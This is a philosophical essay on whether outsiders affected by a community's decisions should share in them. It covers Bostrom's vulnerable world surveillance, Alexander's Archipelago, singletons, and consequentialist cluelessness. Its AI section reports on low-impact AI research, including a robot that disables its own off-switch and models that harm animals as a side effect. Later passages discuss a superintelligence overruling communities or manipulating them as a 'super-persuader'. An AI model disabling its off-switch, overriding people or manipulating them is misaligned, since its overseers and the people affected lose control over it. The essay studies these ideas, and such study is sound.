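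Unequal votes have an ugly history. According to Lagerspetz, voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid, and people defended such systems partly on the grounds that the rich had more at stake. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money needn't represent a strong interest. A billionaire's loss on one investment may matter less than a poor community's loss of a site important to its traditional way of life.

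If people with more at stake are to get more votes, somebody has to measure the stakes. Goodin warns that people will exaggerate their stakes to get more votes if officials ask them. He prefers to give everyone one vote for representatives who deal with many subjects, because people with little at stake in one subject will often have more at stake in another. That works for a parliament but not for a school board, where parents nearly always have more at stake than other people.

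### Ten locals and eight billion strangers

Weighting votes by stake doesn't protect a small group from a very large one. Suppose ten locals would each lose 100 units from a decision and eight billion strangers would each gain a millionth of a unit. A local's vote would weigh 100 million times as much as a stranger's, but there would be 800 million strangers for every local. The strangers would win with eight-ninths of the vote, since they would gain 8,000 units in total and the locals would lose 1,000.

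The result also depends on how much each stranger gains, which nobody today could measure. If each gained less than an eighth of a millionth, the locals would win instead.

Someone who cares only about totals will side with the strangers, because the world gains 7,000 overall. Angell and Huseby have a reason to object if the locals' vital interests are at stake. They think people's equal moral worth rules out sacrificing the vital interests of some to benefit others, except in extreme cases. But their voting formula doesn't include that rule, and on its own it would let the strangers win.

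*Limited aggregation* builds a similar ban into the way we add up claims. Trivial claims can't combine to outweigh a serious one, however many there are, but claims of comparable seriousness can. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an example in 1998. Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him immediately would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought we should do it, however many people were watching. Many people who agree would still choose to save a large enough number of people from paralysis over saving one person from death. In the case of the ten locals, limited aggregation disregards all eight billion tiny gains.

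The main difficulty for limited aggregation is that claims can be of any size. A loss of 50 is presumably serious enough to compete with a loss of 100, so enough people losing 50 each should outweigh ten people losing 100 each. Enough people losing 25 each should then outweigh the people losing 50. After 27 halvings, the losses are below a millionth. Each step seems reasonable, and together they imply that enough of these tiny losses would outweigh the original ten, but limited aggregation rules this out.

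A defender can draw a sharp line somewhere along the chain, but then a tiny difference in harm decides whether a claim counts at all. The defender can instead accept every step but reject the conclusion. Then each group has a weaker claim than the next, and the last has a weaker claim than the first, so whichever group we help, another has a stronger claim.

Repeating the choice causes a more practical problem. Suppose the world's eight billion people are divided into 800 million groups of ten, and each group is the locals in one such choice. If the locals win every time, each person avoids one loss of 100 but misses about 800 million gains of a millionth each, which add up to 800. Everyone would be better off if the strangers won every time.

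Limited aggregation can give the right answer here if we compare each person's gains and losses over the whole series, because a loss of 800 isn't trivial. But then someone has to say which decisions belong to the same series, just as judges had to say which farmers to count with Filburn. Even when small effects add up to a serious loss for each person, a wider body could address them with one general rule for all the groups, without taking over each group's decision.

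### What outsiders can claim without deciding

People outside a community might want a vote on its decisions, but they might also want a say, consideration or compensation. They have a say if they can speak at a hearing or lobby the people in charge. They receive consideration if the decision-makers take account of their interests, which is possible even for people who can't speak for themselves. Compensation makes up for a loss, for example through a price or a bargain, but the same people still make the decision. Outsiders share in deciding only if they can help settle the matter, through a binding vote or a veto.

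Lagerspetz thinks that a significant effect on someone's life usually creates a right to be heard, which might include a right to information or to an appeal. He denies that the effect alone creates a right to an equal vote. Employers and hospitals often consult the people they affect without giving each of them equal power.

Sweden's nuclear power station at Barsebäck, just across the water from Copenhagen, shows how much can depend on such influence. Arrhenius observes that Danes would probably have suffered most from a serious accident, but only Swedes elected the parliament that controlled the plant. Danes could still lobby, and Sweden closed the last reactor in 2005 after years of Danish pressure. A poor country with less access to Swedish politicians might have had to wait longer.

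The table applies these distinctions to the village's Sunday closing and the gun in Texas.

| Claim | Householder on the busy road | Countries that would get worse storms |
|---|---|---|
| Having a say | A hearing before the village council | A place in talks before anyone fires the gun |
| Being considered | The council counts the extra traffic | An honest study of where the storms would strike |
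| Being compensated | Money or a traffic scheme | Payment for flooded homes and ruined crops |
| Deciding | No strong claim | A strong claim to a share |

The householder's losses are modest and fairly easy to put right, but the storms could kill people, and nobody can move out of the atmosphere. Those countries have good reason to refuse an arrangement that lets one state fire over their objections as long as it hears them and pays for some of the damage.

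But a worldwide vote might not protect them either. If 60% of the world's people expected better weather and 40% expected worse storms, the majority could vote to fire the gun. Weighted votes would help the minority only if its total losses exceeded the majority's total gains. People in the path of the storms may need a rule against anyone doing certain things to them more than they need one vote in eight billion.

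## One world enforcer with a short list of tasks

A rule against firing the gun is little use unless someone can stop a billionaire in Texas from firing it, and no world body can do that today. Some writers accept that a few matters need a global authority that can use force, but try to keep it out of everything else. If that worked, the village could keep its vote on Sunday closing and still be protected from the worst things strangers might do.

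### When one person can destroy a city

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for such an authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We can't put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than care.

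His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. In reality, the essential materials are very hard to produce, and only nine states have the bomb. A government that learned of the discovery could close physics departments and confiscate the materials, but other people would work out the secret, and a few would use it out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

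The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

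Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could destroy a city, and the police stopped 99% of them, the world would still lose 80 cities. The threat of punishment wouldn't deter them, so the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Since nobody knows who they are, the police would have to watch everyone.

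This makes private acts everyone's business in a way that shop hours are not. Suppose each attack would kill a million people. A person chosen at random then has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, so leaving that person unwatched would lead to one death on average. Any sensible threshold would include an effect that large. The risk also crosses borders, since one state that refused to watch its citizens would leave all the others exposed. Bostrom compares such a state to one too weak to drive out pirates.

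The case for watching everyone depends on a single act being able to do enormous damage, so it doesn't extend to small harms that add up. Bostrom also imagines a much worse version of global warming, in which many people each contribute a little to a catastrophe. States would have to agree on limits, and a world body might have to compel reluctant ones. But the damage builds up slowly, so the authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape.

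### A tag round every neck

Bostrom describes a possible form of intensive surveillance in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI software would interpret the recordings as they come in and send anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or call the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost $140 per person each year, or less than 1% of world output.

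He gave the tag its Orwellian name on purpose. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't say whether the surveillance would be desirable overall. Despots could use it against rebels, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival left to show people a better way. Even building the system and leaving it on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He still considers building it in advance because it would take years, and a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning.

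He also keeps the tasks few. The police would need to suppress only acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and the world body would need to make states cooperate only to settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization. The village could still close its shops on Sundays. But even a very short list of banned acts can take enormous power to enforce, and the villagers would still have to wear their tags.

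In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that an enforcer with only one task would take on others to stay in power. It would have to crush dissent, since its overthrow would end the protection it provides. It would also have reason to hold back new industries that might produce rivals and to keep the most dangerous weapons for itself. Tabarrok would rather speed up protective inventions, such as vaccines and masks cheap enough to stop a man-made epidemic.

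Readers of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Bostrom analyses surveillance more than he recommends it. They added that, by definition, ordinary protection can't handle a black ball of this kind, and that a vaccine might be invented but not reach everyone before the first attack. They are right about the thought experiment. But we don't know whether any real technology is like that, and Tabarrok's point about staying in power applies either way.

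Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that repression would create more people who want to destroy everything. His example is a character in a Chinese novel whose suffering in the Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion. A novel is weak evidence, and Bostrom's figures suggest the effect would have to be large to matter. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would require one attacker or thousands. By the same reasoning, doubling the number would raise the risk by about as much.

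Ćirković also proposes mapping dangerous technologies in advance so that governments could restrict particular lines of research, which would mean watching far fewer people. Bostrom suggests starting with limited steps, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories, though he warns that they would cover only some of the dangers. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wants a solution that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions, and considers a tax on dangerous AI. A tax might restrain companies, but it wouldn't deter people who don't mind dying.

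### Alexander's islands

Bostrom starts from a danger and asks how much authority is needed to deal with it. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), Scott Alexander asks what kind of government would let people who disagree about how to live each live in their own way.

Alexander distinguishes two versions of the principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. The strict version counts only violence and theft as harm, while the loose version also counts indirect harms, such as a cigarette billboard that leads more people to smoke. He accepts that such harms can be real. When he was on a diet, he couldn't resist the open boxes of doughnuts that colleagues brought to work, and it didn't help to say that eating them was his free choice.

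But the loose version revives every quarrel that liberalism was meant to settle. One person says gay marriage will spread disease, another says religious schools will lead to hate crimes, and each demands a ban. Alexander thinks such arguments never end. Freedom of religion works because Catholics and Protestants can live together without first agreeing on who is right. The interdependence argument is even looser because it counts effects of every kind, so it would give people still more to fight over.

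Alexander's solution is an imaginary archipelago with room for everyone, where like-minded people start communities with their own rules. Conservatives allow only wholesome films, libertarians allow almost anything, and dieters ban open boxes of doughnuts. A single government, UniGov, oversees them all. Alexander says it does very little, but its tasks cover much more than preventing violence and theft.

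| UniGov's task | Does it follow from the externality criterion? |
|---|---|
| Stopping wars between communities | Yes, because the victims live outside the attacking community |
| Limiting carbon emissions | Yes, because the warming reaches every community |
| Blocking unwanted broadcasts | Only if exposure to ideas counts as an effect |
| Protecting freedom to leave | No, because the person held back is a member |
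| Regulating child-rearing and teaching children about other communities | No, because the children are members |
| Taxing people who leave after using costly services | Yes, though the two communities could settle it themselves |
| Moving money from rich communities to poor ones | No, because it applies whatever made them rich or poor |

Limiting carbon is the task most likely to grow. Alexander introduces it as dealing with externalities, and gives warming that threatens to destroy other communities as an example. If UniGov could act on any externality, the next town could complain to it about Sunday traffic, and the list would no longer limit what UniGov does. The list stays short only if UniGov may act on very serious harms alone. Alexander's example suggests this threshold, but he doesn't state it.

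He handles broadcasts by letting each community decide how much contact it wants with the outside world, so nobody has to prove that a film does harm. This ends the quarrel between communities, but it gives offence far more weight than Mill did, and a resident who wants to watch a film the community has blocked can only do so by leaving.

Freedom to leave is central to the scheme, but the criterion doesn't support it. When a strict Christian community won't let an atheist daughter go, nearly everyone seriously affected lives there, so the criterion would leave the decision with the community. UniGov instead gives her a free ticket out, and will destroy the town if anyone tries to stop her. It also sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities. These tasks rest on the idea that a community may bind its members only if they know of alternatives and are free to go. This condition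 would partly explain why a village may bind people who voted against its Sunday closing. But leaving is harder than it sounds. Alexander notes that few Americans move to Canada, even though many prefer its policies, because they have homes, friends and jobs in the United States.

The tax on people who leave does deal with a spillover. Suppose schooling a child costs a community £120,000, which it recovers through £4,000 a year in extra tax over 30 years. A family that moves away after 12 years has paid £48,000 and leaves its neighbours to pay the other £72,000. UniGov would keep taxing the family in its new home. Alexander wants to tax only people who exploit the system, so officials would have to judge why each family left. A £72,000 bill could also keep a family from leaving even when it has good reasons to go. If the old community had oppressed the family, Alexander suggests that it pay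 UniGov instead, so the community still wouldn't recover the cost of the schooling.

So Alexander's list doesn't come from tracing effects. Most of it is there to let communities live differently without trapping the people inside them.

### Nozick's shorter list

Alexander notes that Nozick had proposed something similar in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains that Nozick thought people differ too much for one society to suit them all. He proposed a framework in which they could form many kinds of community, including very strict ones, under a minimal state. That state would protect people against force, theft and fraud, and enforce contracts. According to *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, it would also stop communities from attacking one another and protect the right to leave.

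Nozick based his list on rights, not effects, so it is shorter than Alexander's. It doesn't include redistribution or a special tax on movers, and a distant factory's small contribution to global warming is hard to classify as force or theft. But both lists must grow to cover children. Parents in an isolated community may leave a child ignorant of other ways of life and unable to cope anywhere else, and a right to leave is of little use to such a child. Nozick saw this difficulty and thought that someone must somehow make sure children know about the alternatives. A state that did this would have to concern itself with what children are taught, as well as with preventing violence.

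### A discreet enforcer

A *singleton* is Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) warns against assuming that a singleton would resemble a big bureaucracy that meddles in details and always seeks more power. A machine singleton might be almost invisible in daily life, acting "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as basic security.

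This weakens the interdependence argument, because a body that can act for everyone needn't decide everything that affects everyone. A singleton could prevent wars and leave decisions about village shops to the villages. But Bostrom defines a singleton by what it can do, which includes defeating any threat to its supremacy and controlling taxation and territory. Even if it used few of its powers, nobody could stop it from taking on more tasks, especially if it also judged the limits of its own mandate.

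### What would keep the list short

Neither Nozick nor Alexander explains how to control a central authority strong enough to do its job. Nozick set the question aside. Alexander imagines people so proud of the Archipelago that most are happy to pay its taxes, but he doesn't say who runs UniGov or how anyone could remove them.

A 2026 essay, *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, argues that a central world body created to deal with nuclear weapons or AI should not take on other good causes, though people often reason that it may as well. The more urgent the body's task, the more important it is to avoid lesser work that could distract or discredit it. The essay's best example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If campaigners used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, the essay argues, its credibility would collapse,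 and Iran would get nuclear weapons without becoming feminist.

This is a good argument about a body that depends on cooperation, because governments are more likely to admit inspectors who are interested in only one thing. But a singleton wouldn't need Iran's permission, so it would risk much less by adding a second task. The argument for a narrow mandate therefore gets weaker as the enforcer gets more powerful. The essay also blames decades of American military failure on the federal government's many domestic programmes, without showing that the programmes caused the failure. And it describes UniGov as having only one task, protecting the right to leave, although Alexander's list is much longer.

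Wording the enforcer's tasks carefully would help a little. The history of the American commerce power suggests that authority over effects tends to grow, and authority over a few named acts should have less room to grow. An aim such as preventing catastrophe can cover almost anything, even if it is listed as a single task. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish a threat, which leads directly to harm, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that make future harm possible. They argue that guarding against risks can spread security measures much more widely than anyone first intended, and that a powerful elite may pass off its own interests as humanity's. An enforcer that could stop only people preparing an attack would have a limited job, but one that also had to remove the conditions that make attacks possible could try to control what chemistry teachers teach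 and what preachers say.

Another possible limit is to let the enforcer suppress only acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Bostrom uses this figure to describe what states can't yet prevent. The limit would protect the village's Sunday closing, because presumably far more than 1% of the world's people don't mind it. But Bostrom's figure describes what the police must be able to do and doesn't restrict what else they may do, so the same cameras could catch people breaking a law that only 51% support.

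People in the Archipelago can restrain a bad community by leaving it, but they can't leave UniGov. Bostrom makes a similar point about singletons. People may emigrate from a state with ruinous policies, and rival states may overtake it, but a bad singleton would face neither check. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies, which would give people alternatives to their own community but not to the enforcer.

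A limit built into the surveillance system itself might hold better, because it wouldn't depend on the enforcer's good intentions. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it works only when several independent parties agree, and reveals only the information needed for a particular decision. Suppose five bodies each held a key and any four had to agree. No single body could then turn the system against its enemies. But any two could block an urgent search, and the main reason for having the system is to stop attacks that might leave the police only hours to act.

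## A superintelligence that could trace every effect

Dividing the keys protects people from an enforcer that turns against them. But the interdependence argument assumes a well-meaning central decider, so suppose a superintelligence serves all of humanity, counts everyone equally and has no aims of its own. It is a tailoring planner with nearly unlimited knowledge. When the village votes to close its shops on Sundays, it lists every effect the closure will have.

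Some of the effects on the list are familiar, such as the £50,000 a year that quiet Sundays are worth to the village and the £8,000 of harm that the extra traffic does in the next town. The list also includes effects that no council could trace. A café just outside the village will lose £300 each Sunday, tinned peas will be a thousandth of a penny cheaper, and forty thousand people abroad would disapprove if they heard about the vote. Over the next two years, eleven children will be born who would not otherwise have existed, and eleven others will never be conceived.

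| Effect | Limit that removes it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| The café's lost takings | Nobody has a right to keep customers | Perhaps help for the owner if the café fails |
| Disapproval abroad | Mill's and Dworkin's reasons for ignoring it | Nothing, unless it points to a real harm in the village |
| Cheaper peas | Price changes mostly move money from one person to another | A tiny net gain or loss |
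| Traffic in the next town | None | A case for signs that steer drivers away from the houses |
| Different children | None so far | Possibly more than everything else together |

Better information makes little difference to the first two entries. Knowing exactly how many people disapprove doesn't make their disapproval count for more, and the café's owner isn't entitled to the customers even if we know the café's losses to the penny.

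The peas are a partial exception, because Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that price effects seldom cancel exactly, and the machine could measure the remainder. Suppose it comes to £2 a year for this village. If a million villages closed their shops, the total would be £2 million a year. That might justify a small change to a tax, but hardly a ruling on whether each village can close its shops on Sundays. The traffic still counts after every limit is applied, but the two councils can deal with it themselves.

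The effects involving the children are harder to dismiss, because they have nothing to do with disapproval or prices, and no effect could be more serious for the people concerned. Until now, everyone has ignored such effects because nobody could foresee them.

### The children nobody could foresee

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used effects of this kind to attack consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In his story, which Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, a bandit raids a German village around 100 BC. On a whim he spares a pregnant woman, who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman thought that ordinary acts often have remote effects on this scale. If so, we have no idea which acts have the best consequences, so consequentialism can't guide us.

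Greaves accepted half of this in *Cluelessness* (2016). If you help an old lady across the road, you delay her and yourself by a few seconds. The two of you then delay other people, and a couple somewhere conceives a different child, because a few seconds are enough to change which sperm reaches the egg. That child's actions over a lifetime will probably matter more than your help did. These effects don't fade with time, and they don't cancel out. If an act has a million remote effects, each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, the typical gap between the total good and the total bad is about 800 units. With four million effects, it is about 1,600.

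But the effects do cancel in expectation, when we weigh each possible result by how likely we think it is. Helping the old lady could lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but as far as we can tell, leaving her at the kerb is just as likely to, so only the effects we can foresee should influence the choice. The village council can likewise ignore the eleven children, because it can't tell whether they will do more good than the eleven who would have been born instead.

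Lenman had rejected this step because it treats possibilities as equally likely whenever we have no evidence either way, and that rule sometimes contradicts itself. Suppose we know only that someone will take a book from a shelf. Under the rule, the chance that the book is red is a half if we list the possibilities as red and not red, but much less if we list every colour. Greaves replies that the rule can fail for the book and still be right for a coin we know nothing about, and that the case of the old lady is like that of the coin.

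*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that Greaves can separate the easy cases from the hard ones. Someone who shares that doubt could turn to *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014). It argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we don't know most of a single act's effects. Letting villages set their own shop hours might be such a pattern.

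### What changes when a machine can foresee them

Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if we have clear reason to think one choice makes it more likely than another does, even if it is very unlikely either way. The eleven children are therefore unforeseeable for the council but might be foreseeable for the machine.

The machine's predictions could outweigh the villagers' concerns even if they were barely better than chance. Suppose the two groups of children would lead to futures that differ in value by £1 billion. The council has no idea which future is better, so for the council the expected difference is zero. If the machine is 50.01% confident that opening the shops leads to the better future, the expected gain is 0.02% of £1 billion, or £200,000. The village's quiet is worth only £42,000 more than the harm from traffic, so the machine would favour opening the shops whatever the villagers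 thought about quiet and traffic. The same could happen when they voted on a park bench.

Better prediction can widen the externality criterion. A test that depends partly on how certain an effect is, like the one Goodin needs for local matters, covers more effects as prediction improves. An essay replying to Lenman, *consequentialism and cluelessness*, argues that consequences we can't foresee still matter in principle. If that's right, a machine that could foresee them would have a reason to count them.

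A superintelligence may not be able to see that far. Shiller argues that if genuinely random events are common, the effects of ordinary acts soon dissipate. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack makes no difference to which card you draw after a fair shuffle, and chance events in the generations between the bandit and Hitler may have had a similar effect. So the bandit's mercy may not have made someone like Hitler any more likely, even though it made Hitler himself possible.

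Shiller gives one part in a hundred billion billion as an example of a negligible change in the odds. Even if the better future were worth a million billion pounds more than the worse one, a change that small would be worth only a thousandth of a penny. But the argument depends on whether any events are truly random, and nobody knows whether physics allows that.

In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) raises a more basic doubt about comparing all the consequences of two acts. He thinks the comparison makes no sense on one reading, and on another rests on a startling assumption about what would have happened otherwise.

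The villagers also have a reply that would hold even if the machine's predictions were perfect. A child who exists because the shops were closed can hardly complain about the vote, since she would not have existed without it, and the child who would have been born instead never exists to complain. The remaining people who might complain are those whom these children will later help or harm. If the machine predicts that one of the eleven will design a bridge that collapses, it could warn the bridge's inspectors in forty years' time and leave the shop hours alone.

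This reply is weaker when the effect is a broad trend that nobody could easily reverse later. In Greaves's own hard case of this kind, bed nets save children from malaria, which also changes how many people there will be, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether the change in population is good. Sunday closing could raise the same problem if a shared day off led people to have more children. The machine might predict the increase exactly, but it would still need a view on whether a larger population is better. People disagree about that partly because they have different values, and a forecast can't settle such a disagreement.

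### How AI researchers met the same problem

AI researchers ran into a small version of this problem when they tried to stop AI systems from doing accidental damage. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its way. Nobody can list every such object in advance, so researchers looked for a general penalty for changing the world.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea a simple form. The AI maximizes u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact and μ sets the weight given to impact. R is hard to define because everything an AI does or doesn't do changes the future in some way. One suggestion was to describe the world with billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. The AI would get a penalty if turning it on greatly changed the probabilities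 of different values for these measurements.

In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI gives an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this swings a close election. They didn't want to count the choice of breakfast as high impact, because nobody could have predicted the result. They also noted that their approach is easier when an AI has difficulty predicting such effects. An AI that could predict how the apricots would affect the election would have to treat the choice of breakfast as a political decision.

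A penalty also needs a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare with the one the AI brings about. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that the wrong baseline makes a robot interfere. In one toy example, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot takes the sushi away, because eating it can't be undone. In another, a robot is rewarded for saving a vase from the belt. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, it collects its reward and then puts the vase back to break, as it would have without the robot. A superintelligence that tried to prevent every irreversible change would have to stop villagers from doing most of what they do.

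Krakovna and colleagues instead compared each act with doing nothing at that moment. Their penalty, called *relative reachability*, is the average reduction in the robot's ability to reach other possible states of its surroundings. It counts breaking a hundred vases as worse than breaking one, which some earlier penalties did not.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalized this into *attainable utility preservation*. They gave the robot extra goals that it wasn't supposed to pursue, and penalized it for changing how well it could pursue them. For taking action a in situation s, the robot receives

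R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, nothing)

R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ is the best the robot could still do on extra goal i after taking the action, or after doing nothing. The formula adds up the changes between these two values over all the extra goals and divides the total by what the robot could still have achieved after doing nothing. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

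Suppose there are three extra goals, on which the robot could score 10, 6 and 4 if it did nothing. Pushing a crate aside changes these scores to 9, 6 and 5, a total change of 2 out of 20, or 0.1. Pushing the crate into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, changes them to 4, 1 and 5, a total change of 12 out of 20, or 0.6. With λ at 0.67, a task worth 1 is worth about 0.93 if the robot pushes the crate aside and 0.60 if it pushes the crate into the corner, so the robot will accept a somewhat longer route to avoid the corner. The formula penalizes gains as well as losses because a robot that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal.

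Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids and found that even randomly chosen extra goals worked. As few as five were enough, probably because an act that interferes with one goal often interferes with many others. But the robot still disabled its off-switch under the simplest version of the method, and it never finished its task when λ was above 1.

Applied to the village, this idea means that an effect on outsiders would count only if it changes what people can still do. The cannery can look for other buyers, and the village can repeal its law. People have much the same opportunities whichever set of eleven children is born. A poisoned river or a flooded coast, however, takes opportunities away. This test ignores too much, since a noisy road can make people miserable without stopping them from doing anything. But it gives a reason to disregard the law's effect on which children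 are born, even when the machine can foresee it.

Later work exposed gaps in these methods. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed them, along with a 2020 proposal to reward an AI for keeping future tasks possible, and concluded that any useful measure of impact depends on what people care about. If impact were measured only by how much matter was displaced, disturbing the planets' orbits over a billion years would count as worse than killing everyone on Earth. Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either, because a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash.

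*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on teaching AI to care for people, identifies a gap that matters more for the village. The future-task method and attainable utility preservation protect the AI's own options, so an AI could take away someone else's options while leaving its own unchanged.

Researchers have also tested whether language models will give up resources to avoid a side effect. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a model can drive over an animal or use fuel to avoid it, and its task doesn't mention the harm. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. A superintelligence might likewise give more weight to some people's losses than to others', without anyone intending it.

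### What writers on superintelligence would leave to the village

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that a superintelligence should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. The machine would act only where those wishes agreed, and it would need more agreement to steer people's future more narrowly. The village would probably keep its vote, because even much wiser people are unlikely to agree on the right hours for its shops. But if they all favoured a shared day of rest, the machine would have a reason to impose one, and villagers who objected could not check what their wiser selves thought.

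Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask what people should want while nobody knows who will control a superintelligence. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. So it would be desirable for everyone to keep a good deal of control over their own life, through guaranteed power or inalienable rights. This protects an individual shopkeeper more clearly than it protects the village, whose vote binds even the shopkeepers who opposed it.

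Bostrom and colleagues emphasize compensation for outsiders. A girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk from building a superintelligence, so they think fairness entitles her to some of the benefits. They also expect superintelligence to create enough wealth to satisfy many values that people now give up only because of the cost. Quiet Sundays might be one of these. If machines could deliver the shopping silently and nobody had to work, the villagers would have their quiet without having to decide anything.

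In a series of essays in 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith stressed the importance of respecting boundaries. An AI that kills everyone to make paperclips has strange tastes, but it also takes what belongs to other people. People with very different values can live together if they respect one another's boundaries. On this view, a superintelligence with excellent values could still wrong the villagers by overruling them. But to respect the village's boundary, it would first have to know where that boundary was, and the traffic already crosses the obvious one.

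Negative human rights, which are rights not to be treated in certain ways, could also set the boundary. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a plan by Bajgar and Horenovsky for AI systems that learn to recognize actions that might violate these rights and refuse to take them, whatever their other goals. This plan would stop the machine from imprisoning the villagers, but it probably wouldn't protect their choice of shop hours.

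Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, would rather have no central machine. In 2025 Tang proposed local AIs modelled on *kami*, the spirits that Shinto associates with particular places. An AI that looked after a river would have no authority over the forest. Its makers would cap its resources and set an expiry date, and it would need new democratic approval before it could take on anything else.

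But rivers and forests affect each other. If loggers strip a hillside, mud will fill the river. The two AIs could bargain, as Krier's agents would, but if that failed they would need someone with authority over both. Critics of Tang's idea also expect that AIs that try to expand will overwhelm those that don't. Tang replies that people can develop technology that makes defence easier than attack, so that local AIs could defend themselves. Nobody knows yet whether such technology would work against a superintelligence.

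### Authority on loan

Under most of these proposals, the village might choose its own shop hours for centuries. But suppose the machine can withdraw that permission whenever it judges that doing so would be best for everyone.

The village may not have lost anything. The shops close when the villagers want them to, and the machine would intervene only if the expected gain to others exceeded the village's loss. Villages already hold most of their powers on similar terms, because a state can usually change the law that grants them. Authority that nobody could withdraw would also be dangerous if the village began to poison the river or mistreat its shop staff.

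But a permission can be worth less than a right even if nobody ever withdraws it. Suppose the village could spend £100,000 on a hall for Sunday gatherings, which would be worth £8,000 a year for 20 years as long as the shops stayed closed. If the village had a secure right to close the shops, the hall would be worth £160,000, and the villagers would build it. If they thought there was a one-in-ten chance after each year that the machine would open the shops, the hall would be worth only about £70,000 on average. They wouldn't build it, and they would be worse off even if the machine never interfered.

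The machine could promise not to interfere. If the villagers then estimated the yearly risk of interference at one in a hundred, the hall would be worth about £146,000, and they would build it. But a machine that always does what is best overall will break a promise if it expects breaking it to do more good than keeping it, after counting the damage to trust. Something other than its calculations would have to bind the machine for the promise to be fully reliable.

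On Pettit's republican view, the machine's power to interfere would also make the villagers unfree, even if it never used that power. At their meetings, they might argue about what the machine would allow instead of what they wanted from their Sundays.

A defender of the machine can reply that people live happily with many powers that others could take away, and that the loss of status is small compared with a flood or famine the machine might prevent. That argument is convincing for such disasters, but it doesn't explain why the machine needs the power to withdraw control of shop hours.

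Even a secure right to choose might not protect the villagers if the machine also advised them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. A machine with that ability could let the village vote every year and still determine the result every time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest treating people's consent as valid only if they had a qualified AI adviser of their own, which for the villagers would mean one that didn't work for the centre.

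### A judge of its own powers

A constitution could let the machine overrule the village only to prevent serious harm to outsiders. But someone would have to decide what counted as harm and how serious it had to be. Suppose some people in the next town feel pressure to go to church because their neighbours now have Sundays free. The machine could overrule the village's vote if it classified their complaint as serious harm, but not if it classified it as disapproval. Either classification could be reasonable, so a machine that classifies effects also helps to set its own powers.

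There is a good case for letting it do so. The machine would know the facts better than any court, could treat similar villages alike, and would have no career to advance. Human courts also rule on the limits of their own jurisdiction. For example, the judges who police the European Union's powers belong to one of its institutions.

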